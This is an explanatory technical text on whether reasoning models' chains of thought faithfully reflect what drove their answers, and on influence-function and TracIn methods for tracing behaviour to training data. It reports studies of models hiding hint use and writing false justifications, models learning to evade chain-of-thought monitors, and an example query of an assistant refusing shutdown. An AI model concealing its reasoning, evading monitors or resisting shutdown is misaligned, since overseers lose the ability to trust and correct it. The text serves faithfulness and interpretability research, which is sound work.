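The best-known hint experiment is Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As Young describes it, the researchers added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where the hint influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning, which did not acknowledge the hint, tended to be longer than faithful reasoning.

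Young repeated the design in March 2026 on 12 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download). Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option, and another was that someone had obtained the answer key without authorisation. Young counted a case as influenced if the model changed its answer to the one in the hint. The five hints given as added text produced 10,276 such cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning relied on the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with almost no relation to model size.

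Young also scored the same cases with a second method, which counted any keyword match as an acknowledgment and sent cases without one to a panel of three other models. The two methods often disagreed.

| Hint | Influenced cases | Acknowledged, Claude judge | Acknowledged, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
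| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor's opinion probably comes from reasoning that mentions the professor and then argues for the answer on other grounds. A keyword match counts that as disclosure, while a judge looking for reliance may not. The choice of method also affects the rankings, with Qwen3.5-27B first of the 12 models by keywords and panel but seventh by the Claude judge. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with the Claude judge, almost double its 2025 figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. These percentages therefore mean little without the hint's wording and the judge's instructions.

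The denominator is also uncertain. Young ran each question once without a hint and once with each hint, so a model that was nearly evenly split between two options could have switched for a reason other than the hint. Young would then have counted its reasoning as unfaithful for not mentioning a hint that had no effect.

Models mentioned the hint far more often in their reasoning than in the final answer shown to the user. By a rough keyword count, in cases where the hint influenced the answer, about 87.5% mentioned it in the reasoning and 28.6% in the final answer. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment, but they were instructed to select exactly one answer, and a short reply to that instruction would naturally leave out the hint.

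### Rewarding only the outcome

In the version of GRPO described earlier, every token of a rollout receives the same advantage. Suppose two rollouts in a group of four end in a refund and a satisfied customer, while the other two fail. In one of the successful rollouts the agent reasons from the memory entry, and in the other it writes about goodwill. Both get an advantage of +1 on every token, so the update reinforces the true account and the false one equally. The reward favours one piece of reasoning over another only if that reasoning leads to better results, so it hardly constrains what the model writes when the model can reach the answer without the reasoning.

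In the Anthropic study, researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints, and the models learned to do so. According to Young, the models acknowledged the hints less than 2% of the time. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, adds that they often wrote false justifications for the wrong answers instead. Penalising suspicious content in the reasoning is a risky remedy. Davies and Bearman warn that it can teach a model to hide its intentions without changing its behaviour.

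In April 2026, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured what happens to reasoning over a whole course of such training. Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) tests whether the model's answer depends on the text. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each token $k$, force the model to answer, and record the probability $p_k$ that it gives to its eventual answer. They compare this with $p_T$, the probability after all $T$ tokens:

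$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}\big(\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 when they do not overlap. Suppose the reasoning has 100 tokens. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 at every cut, CIR is 0, because the answer was as likely before the reasoning as after it. If the probability is 0.1 for the first 75 tokens and 0.9 afterwards, each of those 75 contributes 0.53 and CIR is about 0.40. The measure can underrate reasoning that determines the answer early. If the first 10 tokens produce the whole increase and the other 90 check the result, CIR is only 0.05.

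Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) tests whether an outsider could follow the reasoning. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and give the rest to a second model, the verifier, once with the original question and once without it. SR is 1 if the verifier gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. Yu and colleagues call this a permissive measure, since reasoning can pass with steps missing. As defined, SR also doesn't compare the verifier's answers with the original model's answer, so reasoning that clearly pointed to a different answer would pass.

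They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks, rewarding only the answer. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. After training, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1. In a matrix-manipulation task, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to restating the required operations, with no intermediate matrices. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy had improved by more than 50 percentage points.

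The strongest evidence that the reasoning did not contribute to the answers comes from a second round of training, in which the model had to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason was on average about 5 points less accurate than the one trained to answer directly, but on the other tasks it was 18 points more accurate. This comparison does not depend on cutting sentences short, which, like blurring a game screen, gives the model input it would rarely encounter.

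Yu and colleagues also found two remedies. The first, tested on eight tasks where both measures were near zero, was to fine-tune the model on a stronger model's worked reasoning, with the final answers removed, before reinforcement learning. With 64 examples, CIR reached about 0.4 and SR about 0.65 after reinforcement learning, compared with about 0.05 and less than 0.1 without the examples. Accuracy also improved. The second was to add CIR or SR to the reward, which raised both measures and left accuracy about the same. The main experiments used a 3-billion-parameter model that had no earlier training of this kind, so the number of tasks affected may be quite different in a large commercial model.

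### When the task needs the reasoning

The 18-point advantage also supports a reply to the sceptics. If a model cannot do a task without writing out the steps, the steps must contain at least some of the work, and a reader can learn from them. Davies and Bearman make this necessity the first condition for monitoring an agent through its reasoning. In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) accept that some misbehaviour will escape such monitoring but still recommend it alongside other safety methods. A monitor only has to notice that something is wrong. If an agent writes "I'll disable the log first", that is enough reason to stop it, even if the text doesn't explain why the agent chose to do so.

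The hint tests may also be too strict. Exame reports on a July 2026 conference paper in which Zaman and Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. A model given the hint that the answer is B might generate reasons why B could be right, and those reasons might lead it to answer B. Its reasoning would then accurately record how it reached B but omit the starting point. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were rated faithful by other measures. However, the missing starting point may be exactly what an investigator needs to explain an agent's decision.

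The reply from necessity is also weakening, because models are getting better at working without written steps and at controlling what they write. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, had more control over its reasoning, and included less incriminating content in it. The evidence came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitors. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was even better at evasion in some tests, according to passages of OpenAI's system card quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Google DeepMind's findings on Gemini 4 Argon were milder. Davies and Bearman report that the company called the model harder to monitor than earlier ones but found that its reasoning was legible and that, after accounting for length, it had no more control over that reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

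OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, found that pretrained models that predict text better can do more without written reasoning, and that some changes of architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its reasoning. The researchers call these imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. In December, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, stated that several of the properties that make systems monitorable were weakening in the institute's pre-deployment tests.

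Reading the reasoning can make a monitor miss more violations. Exame describes an AISI simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records or explain the difference. The reasoning may have made the violations look justified. Models from the same family may also share blind spots, a risk AISI raises, but that alone would not explain why the monitor did worse with more information. In other tests, reading the reasoning helped because it revealed problems that the actions did not.

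### Training models to report what they relied on

Training aimed directly at faithfulness may improve it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This stage uses no monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy one. The method improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately degraded, and helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning was intact. But reasoning can be informative about an action without giving its cause. For example, "I will refund the order" predicts the refund perfectly but omits the memory entry that prompted it. The overview *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that such methods each optimise one proxy for faithfulness, and that the gains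 may not carry over to other measures.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues addressed causes more directly in *Did the Model Use That?* (October 2026). They trained models to end each answer with a line naming the outside information the answer depended on, or "none", and determined the correct line by experiment. Suppose a user suggests the answer X and the model answers X. The researchers remove the suggestion and sample four new answers. If X appears at most once, the suggestion counts as influential. If X appears three or four times, it counts as not influential, because the model would have said X anyway. They discard cases where X appears twice. This resembles leave-one-out attribution, except that the model writes its reasoning and answer again from scratch.

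The first test used eleven frontier models without further training. Nine of them credited an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of influential suggestions a model credits and the share of non-influential suggestions it leaves out. GPT-5 mini's is $(0.71+0.35)/2=0.53$, barely above the 0.50 expected from guessing. The best of the eleven reached 0.66.

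The training method, CREDIT, fine-tunes a model on its own responses after replacing only the last line with the one the experiment supports. The training data covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. The table gives balanced accuracy before and after training, with three types of information that the training did not include.

| Information | In training? | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
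|---|---|---|---|---|
| User suggestion | Yes | 0.49 → 0.86 | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.60 → 0.87 |
| Tool output | Yes | 0.72 → 0.84 | 0.71 → 0.89 | 0.69 → 0.86 |
| Another AI's answer | Yes | 0.56 → 0.81 | 0.81 → 0.92 | 0.61 → 0.87 |
| Question metadata | No | 0.51 → 0.75 | 0.64 → 0.85 | 0.63 → 0.81 |
| Claimed expertise | No | 0.68 → 0.79 | 0.71 → 0.85 | 0.61 → 0.73 |
| Note in the system prompt | No | 0.62 → 0.63 | 0.72 → 0.68 | 0.52 → 0.58 |

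A trivial rule does nearly as well on user suggestions, which makes those results less impressive. The rule attributes the answer to the suggestion whenever the two match, and it scores between 0.76 and 0.89 because models rarely give the suggested wrong answer when no one suggests it. A harder test uses only answers that match the suggestion, so the rule does no better than chance. Qwen3-8B's score on this test rose from 0.49 to 0.77, so it had learned something about which answers it would have given without the suggestion.

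The skill carried over to some new types of information but not to notes in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. This is a serious gap because agents often get their rules there. For Qwen3-8B, the gain on question metadata also shrank from 0.24 to 0.04 when the researchers reworded the metadata. Training on user suggestions alone lowered the same model's score on tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53, because the model had learned to credit either the user or nothing.

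Zhou and colleagues also compared CREDIT with training that puts the acknowledgment in the reasoning. With that training, Qwen3-8B reached 0.74 in its reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in its final answer. CREDIT also made responses less consistent with their reasoning. Its models often draft the last line while reasoning, and the final version contradicted the draft in 26% of the responses that had one, up from 2% before training.

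The experiments used questions with short answers, and an agent's long sequence of tool calls would be harder to label. Redundant sources would also be a problem, as they are for leave-one-out. If two tools both returned X, the correct line by this definition would be "none". Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the models have insight into their own workings. For high-stakes uses, they recommend checking such statements from outside, for instance by rerunning the model without each piece of information.

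## What does an influence function measure?

An influence function estimates a training example's leave-one-out effect without retraining the model. This effect is the change in some measured behaviour when a researcher retrains the model without that example. If an agent gives unrequested refunds in 80% of test conversations, and a version retrained without one rollout does so in 79%, that rollout's leave-one-out effect is −1 percentage point. Two training runs on identical data could easily differ by more than that by chance, so a careful researcher measuring this effect directly would average over several runs with the rollout and several without it.

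The method comes from robust statistics, which studies how much an estimate depends on a few unusual data points. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) credit Jaeckel's unpublished 1972 Bell Laboratories memorandum and Hampel's 1974 work. From 1977, Cook and others used the idea to find the observations that most affected a regression. They worked on small problems, such as a study by Cook and Weisberg with 24 data points and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang (2017) brought the method to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

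### Giving one example slightly more weight

Let $z_1,\dots,z_n$ be the training examples, and let the loss $L(z,\theta)$ measure how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on example $z$. Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss:

$$R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta)$$

Now give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The new best parameters $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ minimise $R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)$. At a minimum the gradient, which is the list of derivatives with respect to each parameter, is zero:

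$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0$$

For a small $\epsilon$ the parameters move only a little, by $\Delta=\hat\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta$. The gradient of $R$ was zero at the old parameters, so at the new ones it is roughly $H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$. In the other term, moving from $\hat\theta$ to $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ makes a difference too small to matter. This leaves $H\Delta+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\approx 0$, and therefore

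$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Usually the question is about a behaviour and not about the parameters themselves. Let the target $f(\theta)$ be a number that measures the behaviour on some query, such as the log-probability of a particular reply to a particular prompt. By the chain rule, the influence of $z$ on $f$ is

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z)=-\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

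The factor on the right, the example's gradient, points in the direction that increases the loss on $z$. The minus sign reverses it, giving the direction in which extra weight on $z$ pushes the parameters. An example that the model fits almost perfectly has a gradient near zero, so it has little influence.

The inverse Hessian converts that push into a change in the parameters. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the average loss curves steeply along the first (second derivative 4) and gently along the second (0.25). An equal push on both moves the second sixteen times as far, because moving it raises the loss on the other examples less. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as the resistance of the other training points. The query gradient, on the left, measures how much $f$ changes when the parameters move in each direction. If $f$ depends only on the first parameter, the large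 movement of the second has no effect on $f$.

The Hessian can change whether a training example counts as helpful or harmful. Koh and Liang showed this with a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out the Hessian and compared only the two gradients, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7. With the Hessian included, many of those images turned out to be harmful, because they looked so unlike the test image that they lowered the model's confidence in labelling it a 7.

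When $f$ is a log-probability, a positive score means that giving the example more weight makes the reply more likely, and removing the example should make it less likely. Other conventions are common. Koh and Liang take $f$ to be the loss on a test example, so helpful examples have negative scores. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) reverses that sign, so a positive score again marks an example whose removal would lower the model's confidence. Koh, Ang and colleagues define influence as the effect of removal, which flips the sign again. A reader has to check the sign convention before comparing "top" examples from two papers.

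One of Koh and Liang's experiments shows that influence scores can reveal a problem in the training data. They started with data on about 20,000 diabetic patients, including 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned to hospital after discharge. They deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, leaving one who had not and three who had, then trained a simple statistical model to predict who would return. The model misjudged many children in the test set. For one of those errors, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The child who had not returned pushed the prediction one way, and the other three pushed it the opposite way. Inspecting the model's parameters alone would not have revealed the problem, because 14 of its 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature for being a child.

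### The mean of four numbers

In a small example, the training set is 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the model is a single number $\theta$. With the loss $L(z,\theta)=\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$, the best $\theta$ is the mean, 4. The gradient for an example is $\theta-z$, so for the number 10 it is $4-10=-6$. The second derivative is 1 for every example, so $H=1$. If the target is $\theta$ itself, its gradient is 1, and the influence of the number 10 is $-1\times 1\times(-6)=6$.

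Each example has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so removing one means setting $\epsilon=-1/n$. With four examples, $\epsilon=-1/4$, and the formula predicts a change of $6\times(-1/4)=-1.5$. The actual change is $-2$, because the mean falls from 4 to 2 when only 1, 2 and 3 remain.

| Number removed | Leave-one-out effect on the mean | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00 | +0.75 |
| 2 | +0.67 | +0.50 |
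| 3 | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| 10 | −2.00 | −1.50 |

The predicted change from removing any one number is three-quarters of the actual change, because the formula uses the curvature of the full dataset, and removing an example also removes its share of the curvature. In the average over four, the three remaining numbers supply a curvature of 0.75, so the same push moves the minimum by $1.5/0.75=2$ instead of 1.5. If the number 10 is given extra weight $\epsilon$, the exact mean is $4+6\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$, while the influence function gives the linear approximation $4+6\epsilon$. This approximation overestimates the change when data are added. For example, a second 10 raises the mean by 1.2, but the formula predicts 1.5.

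The gap shrinks as the dataset grows, because each example then contributes less of the curvature. With 25 copies of each number, removing one 10 lowers the mean by 0.0606, and the formula predicts 0.06. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects for the lost curvature by dividing each score by $1-h$, where $h$ is the example's leverage, a measure of how far the fit depends on that example. For a mean, $h=1/n$, so the correction changes 1.5 to exactly 2. The paper's experiments also show that the gap depends on the number of examples relative to the number of parameters. When film reviews far outnumbered the 512 features used to describe them, corrected and uncorrected scores agreed, but the uncorrected scores became less accurate as the researchers reduced the number of reviews.

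The gap between predicted and true effects returns when a group is removed. If all 25 copies of 10 are removed together, the predicted effects add up to a fall of 1.5 in the mean, but the true fall is again 2. In the original four numbers, removing both 3 and 10 lowers the mean by 2.5, twice the predicted 1.25. Koh and colleagues removed groups of between 0.25% and 25% of the training data from simple classifiers on five datasets. The predicted and actual effects had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but the predictions were usually too small. They also built artificial cases in which the prediction for a group had the wrong sign, so the strong correlation on those five datasets is not guaranteed on others.

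According to their analysis, the error can be especially large when few of the remaining examples resemble the ones removed. If the refund agent learned to give refunds from a few hundred similar rollouts, an investigator will want to know the effect of removing all of them, and adding up their separate scores could greatly underestimate that effect.

### What the derivation assumes

The derivation relies on five assumptions, and training a large language model strains most of them.

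| Assumption | Why the formula needs it | How practice departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| The parameters minimise the training loss | Otherwise they would move on further training even with no change in the data | Developers stop training before it converges |
| The Hessian has an inverse | Otherwise many different movements satisfy the equation | Large networks have many equally good sets of parameters |
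| The change in weight is small | The formula follows a straight line from the current model | Investigators want to delete whole groups of examples |
| The rest of the dataset stays fixed | Only one weight varies | In reinforcement learning, a changed policy generates different data |
| The target is a smooth function of the parameters | The formula needs its gradient | "Did it give a refund?" has a yes-or-no answer |

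The four numbers also show how the first two assumptions can fail. For the first, suppose training stopped when $\theta$ was still 5. Training further without the number 10 would lower it by 3, to 2, but training further with the 10 included would have lowered it by 1 anyway. For the second, suppose the model's output is the sum of two parameters, $a+b$. Then $a=4,\,b=0$ fits as well as $a=1,\,b=3$, and the Hessian has no inverse. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of the Hessian and so favours small movements. With $\lambda=0.1$ the formula can be used again, and it predicts that removing 10 lowers $a+b$ by 1.43. This answer depends slightly on the researcher's choice of $\lambda$. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that for neural networks accuracy is sensitive to that choice.

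"Retraining without the example" is also ambiguous when a network has many good solutions. *Importance of training data points* (Rohit and Laird, 2024) distinguishes a cold start, which trains again from random parameters, from a warm start, which continues from the trained model. Both reach the same solution when the loss is smooth and convex (shaped like a single bowl), but they may reach different solutions for a neural network. Influence functions are closer to the warm start.

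In 2022, Bae and others worked out that the damped formula, in a network that has not converged, approximates the proximal Bregman response function. This function describes how the model would change if it had to fit one example better (or worse) while keeping both its parameters and its outputs on the training data close to what they are now. That is a narrower question than what the model would have been like without the example. Grosse, Bae and colleagues, who adopt the function in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), expect it to miss changes such as the formation of complex circuits inside the network during training. How much this matters has to be tested, as does the effect of approximations, such as EK-FAC, that make the calculation possible for large models.

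### Choosing the target

An influence score is always a score for some target, and the choice can change which examples come out on top. For a language model, the usual target is the log-probability of one completion $y$ after a prompt $x$, which is a sum over the tokens of the completion:

$$f(\theta)=\log p_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) describes a query of this kind. In the prompt, a person asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and in the completion the assistant refuses. The most influential training texts are those the method predicts would most raise the probability of that particular refusal.

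An agent's action may extend over several steps. The target can include only text that the policy wrote; messages from customers and tools are part of the history $H_t$ on which each step depends. A natural target is therefore $f(\theta)=\sum_{t\in S}\log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid H_t)$, where $S$ is the set of steps to explain. A training example's influence on this target is the sum of its influences on the individual steps. The following hypothetical scores for the refund agent compare three training examples: a long apologetic dialogue without a refund, a demonstration of correctly formatted tool calls, and a rollout in which a refund satisfied the customer.

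| Target | Apologetic dialogue | Tool-call demonstration | Refund rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the refund | +0.9 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Refund call | −0.1 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Message to the customer | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| All three steps | +1.3 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Status lookup, which the agent did not make | −0.1 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| Refund call minus status lookup | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.9 |

If the target is everything the agent wrote, the apologetic dialogue ranks as most influential, because most of those tokens are polite prose. If the target is the refund call alone, the tool-call demonstration ranks highest, although it would have made any tool call more likely. Only the contrast between the refund and the status lookup singles out the rollout that favoured refunds, so it is the right target for explaining why the agent chose the refund over the lookup.

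A target limited to the refund call also takes the earlier steps as given. If another training example taught the agent to search its memory, and the search turned up the note about well-scored refunds, that example gets no credit for causing the search. Leave-one-out scores for parts of a trajectory have the same weakness when the later steps stay fixed. Including the search in $S$ would give the example some credit, but only for this recorded path, not for others the agent might have taken.

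The log-probability of one exact text can also mislead about the behaviour. Training could make the agent less likely to write this particular refund message but more likely to give refunds with messages worded differently. Averaging over many queries reduces the problem. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, looked for the examples that taught models to decline questions that have no reliable answer. Their target was the average log-probability of suitable responses to 300 such questions, and they divided each response's total by its length so that long ones did not dominate. They call this a proxy, and separately measured how often the models declined. For refunds, the equivalent would be a few hundred conversations that ended in an unrequested refund, and a count of the refunds the agent gives when it runs freely.

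### TracIn

The influence function is computed only at the end of training. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which measures influence over the course of training. In TracIn's ideal form, an example's score is the total fall in the query's loss over all the training steps that used the example. As *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out, this involves no hypothetical change to the training set, which stays fixed while the parameters change over time.

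One step of gradient descent on example $z$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla L(z,\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The loss on a query $z'$ therefore falls by about $\eta\,\nabla L(z,\theta)\cdot\nabla L(z',\theta)$. Adding this up over every step would mean replaying the whole of training, so the practical version uses a few saved copies of the parameters, called checkpoints:

$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(z,z')=\sum_{k}\eta_k\,\nabla L(z,\theta_k)\cdot\nabla L(z',\theta_k)$$

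The method from Garima and colleagues doesn't require inverting a Hessian. They call training examples with positive scores proponents, because these examples reduce the query's loss, and those with negative scores opponents.

Suppose the model of the four numbers starts at 0 and rises towards 4 with a learning rate of 0.1, the query is a new number, 5, and there are checkpoints at $\theta=1$ and $\theta=3$. For the training example 10, the example and query gradients are −9 and −4 at the first checkpoint, which contribute $0.1\times 36=3.6$. At the second they are −7 and −2, which contribute 1.4, so the example's score is 5.0. The training example 2 contributes +0.4 at the first checkpoint, where it pulls the estimate up towards 5, and −0.2 at the second, where it pulls the estimate down, away from 5. Its score is +0.2, which makes it a weak proponent.

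The influence function gives the example 2 the opposite sign from TracIn. At the end of training the estimate is 4, and extra weight on 2 would move it further from 5. Retraining without 2 confirms this, since the mean of 1, 3 and 10 is 4.67, which is closer to 5. Both methods are correct, but they measure different things. TracIn measures what the example contributed during training, while the influence function measures how the finished model would change if the example counted for slightly more or less, which is what an investigator needs to know when deciding whether to delete data.

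The result also depends on which checkpoints are used. A third checkpoint at $\theta=4$ would contribute −0.2 and bring example 2's score to zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that relying on selected checkpoints can reduce accuracy. Garima and colleagues found that checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling fast were more informative than evenly spaced ones.

Garima and colleagues make a good argument that leave-one-out effects can understate a training text's importance when near-copies of it remain in the data, as happened with the two weather forecasts in the booking example. TracIn credits each copy for the steps in which training used it.

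### Comparing scores with retraining

A sensible-looking list of influential examples shows only that the scores are plausible, not that they are faithful. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS) to test faithfulness. The tester draws random, equal-sized subsets of the training data, retrains a model on each, and records the target. The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores it gives to the examples in that subset. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the predictions and the recorded targets. It is 1 when they put the subsets in the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated.

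The four numbers have six subsets of size two. In the table, each number's influence score is its difference from the mean: −3, −2, −1 and +6. A cruder method ignores the signs and uses 3, 2, 1 and 6.

| Training subset | Mean after retraining | Sum of influence scores | Sum of unsigned distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | −5 | 5 |
| 1, 3 | 2.0 | −4 | 4 |
| 2, 3 | 2.5 | −3 | 3 |
| 1, 10 | 5.5 | +3 | 9 |
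| 2, 10 | 6.0 | +4 | 8 |
| 3, 10 | 6.5 | +5 | 7 |

The influence scores rank all six subsets correctly, which gives an LDS of 1. The unsigned distances rank the subsets containing 10 above the others but reverse the order within each group of three, which gives an LDS of 0.54. For real models, the tester averages the LDS over many queries, and Park and colleagues find that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough for a stable estimate.

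Because the LDS uses only ranks, it can be perfect even when the predicted effect sizes are wrong. The influence scores in the table have an LDS of 1, although they underestimate the effect of removing 3 and 10 by half. Random subsets also almost never test the removal of all the rollouts that taught a behavior. If 400 rollouts taught the agent to give refunds, a random half of the data will nearly always contain about 200 of them. A method could have a high LDS and still be wrong about what would happen if all 400 were removed.

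## How are influence scores computed for large language models, and at what cost?

The influence formula multiplies a query gradient, an inverse Hessian and the gradient of a training example. In the earlier example with four numbers, each of these factors was a single number. For a model with 7 billion parameters, each gradient is a list of 7 billion numbers, and the Hessian has 7 billion rows and 7 billion columns. At 16 bits per entry, the Hessian would fill about 98 billion gigabytes, so nobody can store it, let alone invert it. The training examples also require a lot of computation, because each one needs its own gradient and a pretraining corpus can contain hundreds of millions of documents.

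Researchers first multiply the query gradient by the inverse Hessian, which gives another list of 7 billion numbers. They then take the dot product of that list with each training gradient. Because they work in this order, they do the Hessian step once per query instead of once per training example.

### Multiplying by an inverse without computing it

Koh and Liang used an iterative method called LiSSA for the Hessian step. Let $K$ be the damped Hessian and $v$ the query gradient. Starting from $r_0=v$, LiSSA repeats

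$$r_j=v+(I-\alpha K)\,r_{j-1}$$

where $\alpha$ is a small constant. If $\alpha$ is small enough, $\alpha r_j$ approaches $K^{-1}v$. Take the earlier model with two parameters, whose curvatures were 4 and 0.25, and set $\alpha=0.2$. The result for the steep parameter is within 1% of the right answer after two steps, but the gentle one takes 89. Large networks have an enormous range of curvatures. According to Grosse and colleagues, LiSSA often needs thousands of steps, each at least as expensive as computing a gradient.

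The alternative is to approximate the whole matrix with one that is easy to invert. The simplest approximation keeps only the diagonal, with one curvature value for each parameter. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, say this is often inaccurate because it ignores interactions between parameters. They needed an inverse Hessian for the related task of changing a trained model so that it stops producing certain outputs. They used the K-FAC family of approximations, which includes EK-FAC.

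### EK-FAC step by step

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) starts from the Gauss–Newton Hessian, a version of the Hessian that treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters. Unlike the true Hessian of a network that has not converged, this matrix never has negative curvature, so damping always makes it invertible. For a language model, it equals $\mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$, the average outer product of each gradient $g$ with itself, where the gradients are computed on tokens sampled from the model instead of the real next tokens.

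EK-FAC treats each layer separately. Suppose a layer has $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs, so its weights form a $P\times M$ matrix. For one token, let $a$ be the layer's inputs and $\delta$ the gradient of the loss with respect to its outputs. The gradient with respect to the weights is then $\delta a^\top$. The following steps rely on this product structure.

1. **Factor.** Average $aa^\top$ over many tokens to get an $M\times M$ matrix $A$, and average $\delta\delta^\top$ to get a $P\times P$ matrix $S$. The Kronecker product $A\otimes S$, which contains every entry of $A$ times every entry of $S$, stands in for the layer's full curvature matrix.
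2. **Rotate.** Find the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$, which are the directions that each matrix only stretches, and put them in the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_S$. Write the query gradient for this layer as a $P\times M$ matrix $V$ and compute $V'=Q_S^\top VQ_A$. In these coordinates the approximate curvature is diagonal.
3. **Rescale.** Divide each entry $V'_{ij}$ by $\Lambda_{ij}+\lambda$, where $\Lambda_{ij}$ is the curvature in that direction and $\lambda$ is the damping.
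4. **Rotate back.** If $W$ is the rescaled matrix, the result is $Q_SWQ_A^\top$.

The "eigenvalue correction" changes how $\Lambda$ is computed. The older method, K-FAC, multiplies the eigenvalues of $A$ by those of $S$, which would be correct if inputs and output gradients were independent. Suppose a layer has one input and one output, and $a$ and $\delta$ are both 2 half the time and both 0 otherwise. Then $a^2$ and $\delta^2$ each average 2, so K-FAC estimates the curvature as 4, but the average of $a^2\delta^2$ is 8. EK-FAC gets 8 because it rotates a sample of gradients into the new coordinates and averages the square of each entry. For this step, Grosse and colleagues use the gradient of a whole text, summed over its tokens, so $\Lambda$ also reflects some of the correlation between tokens.

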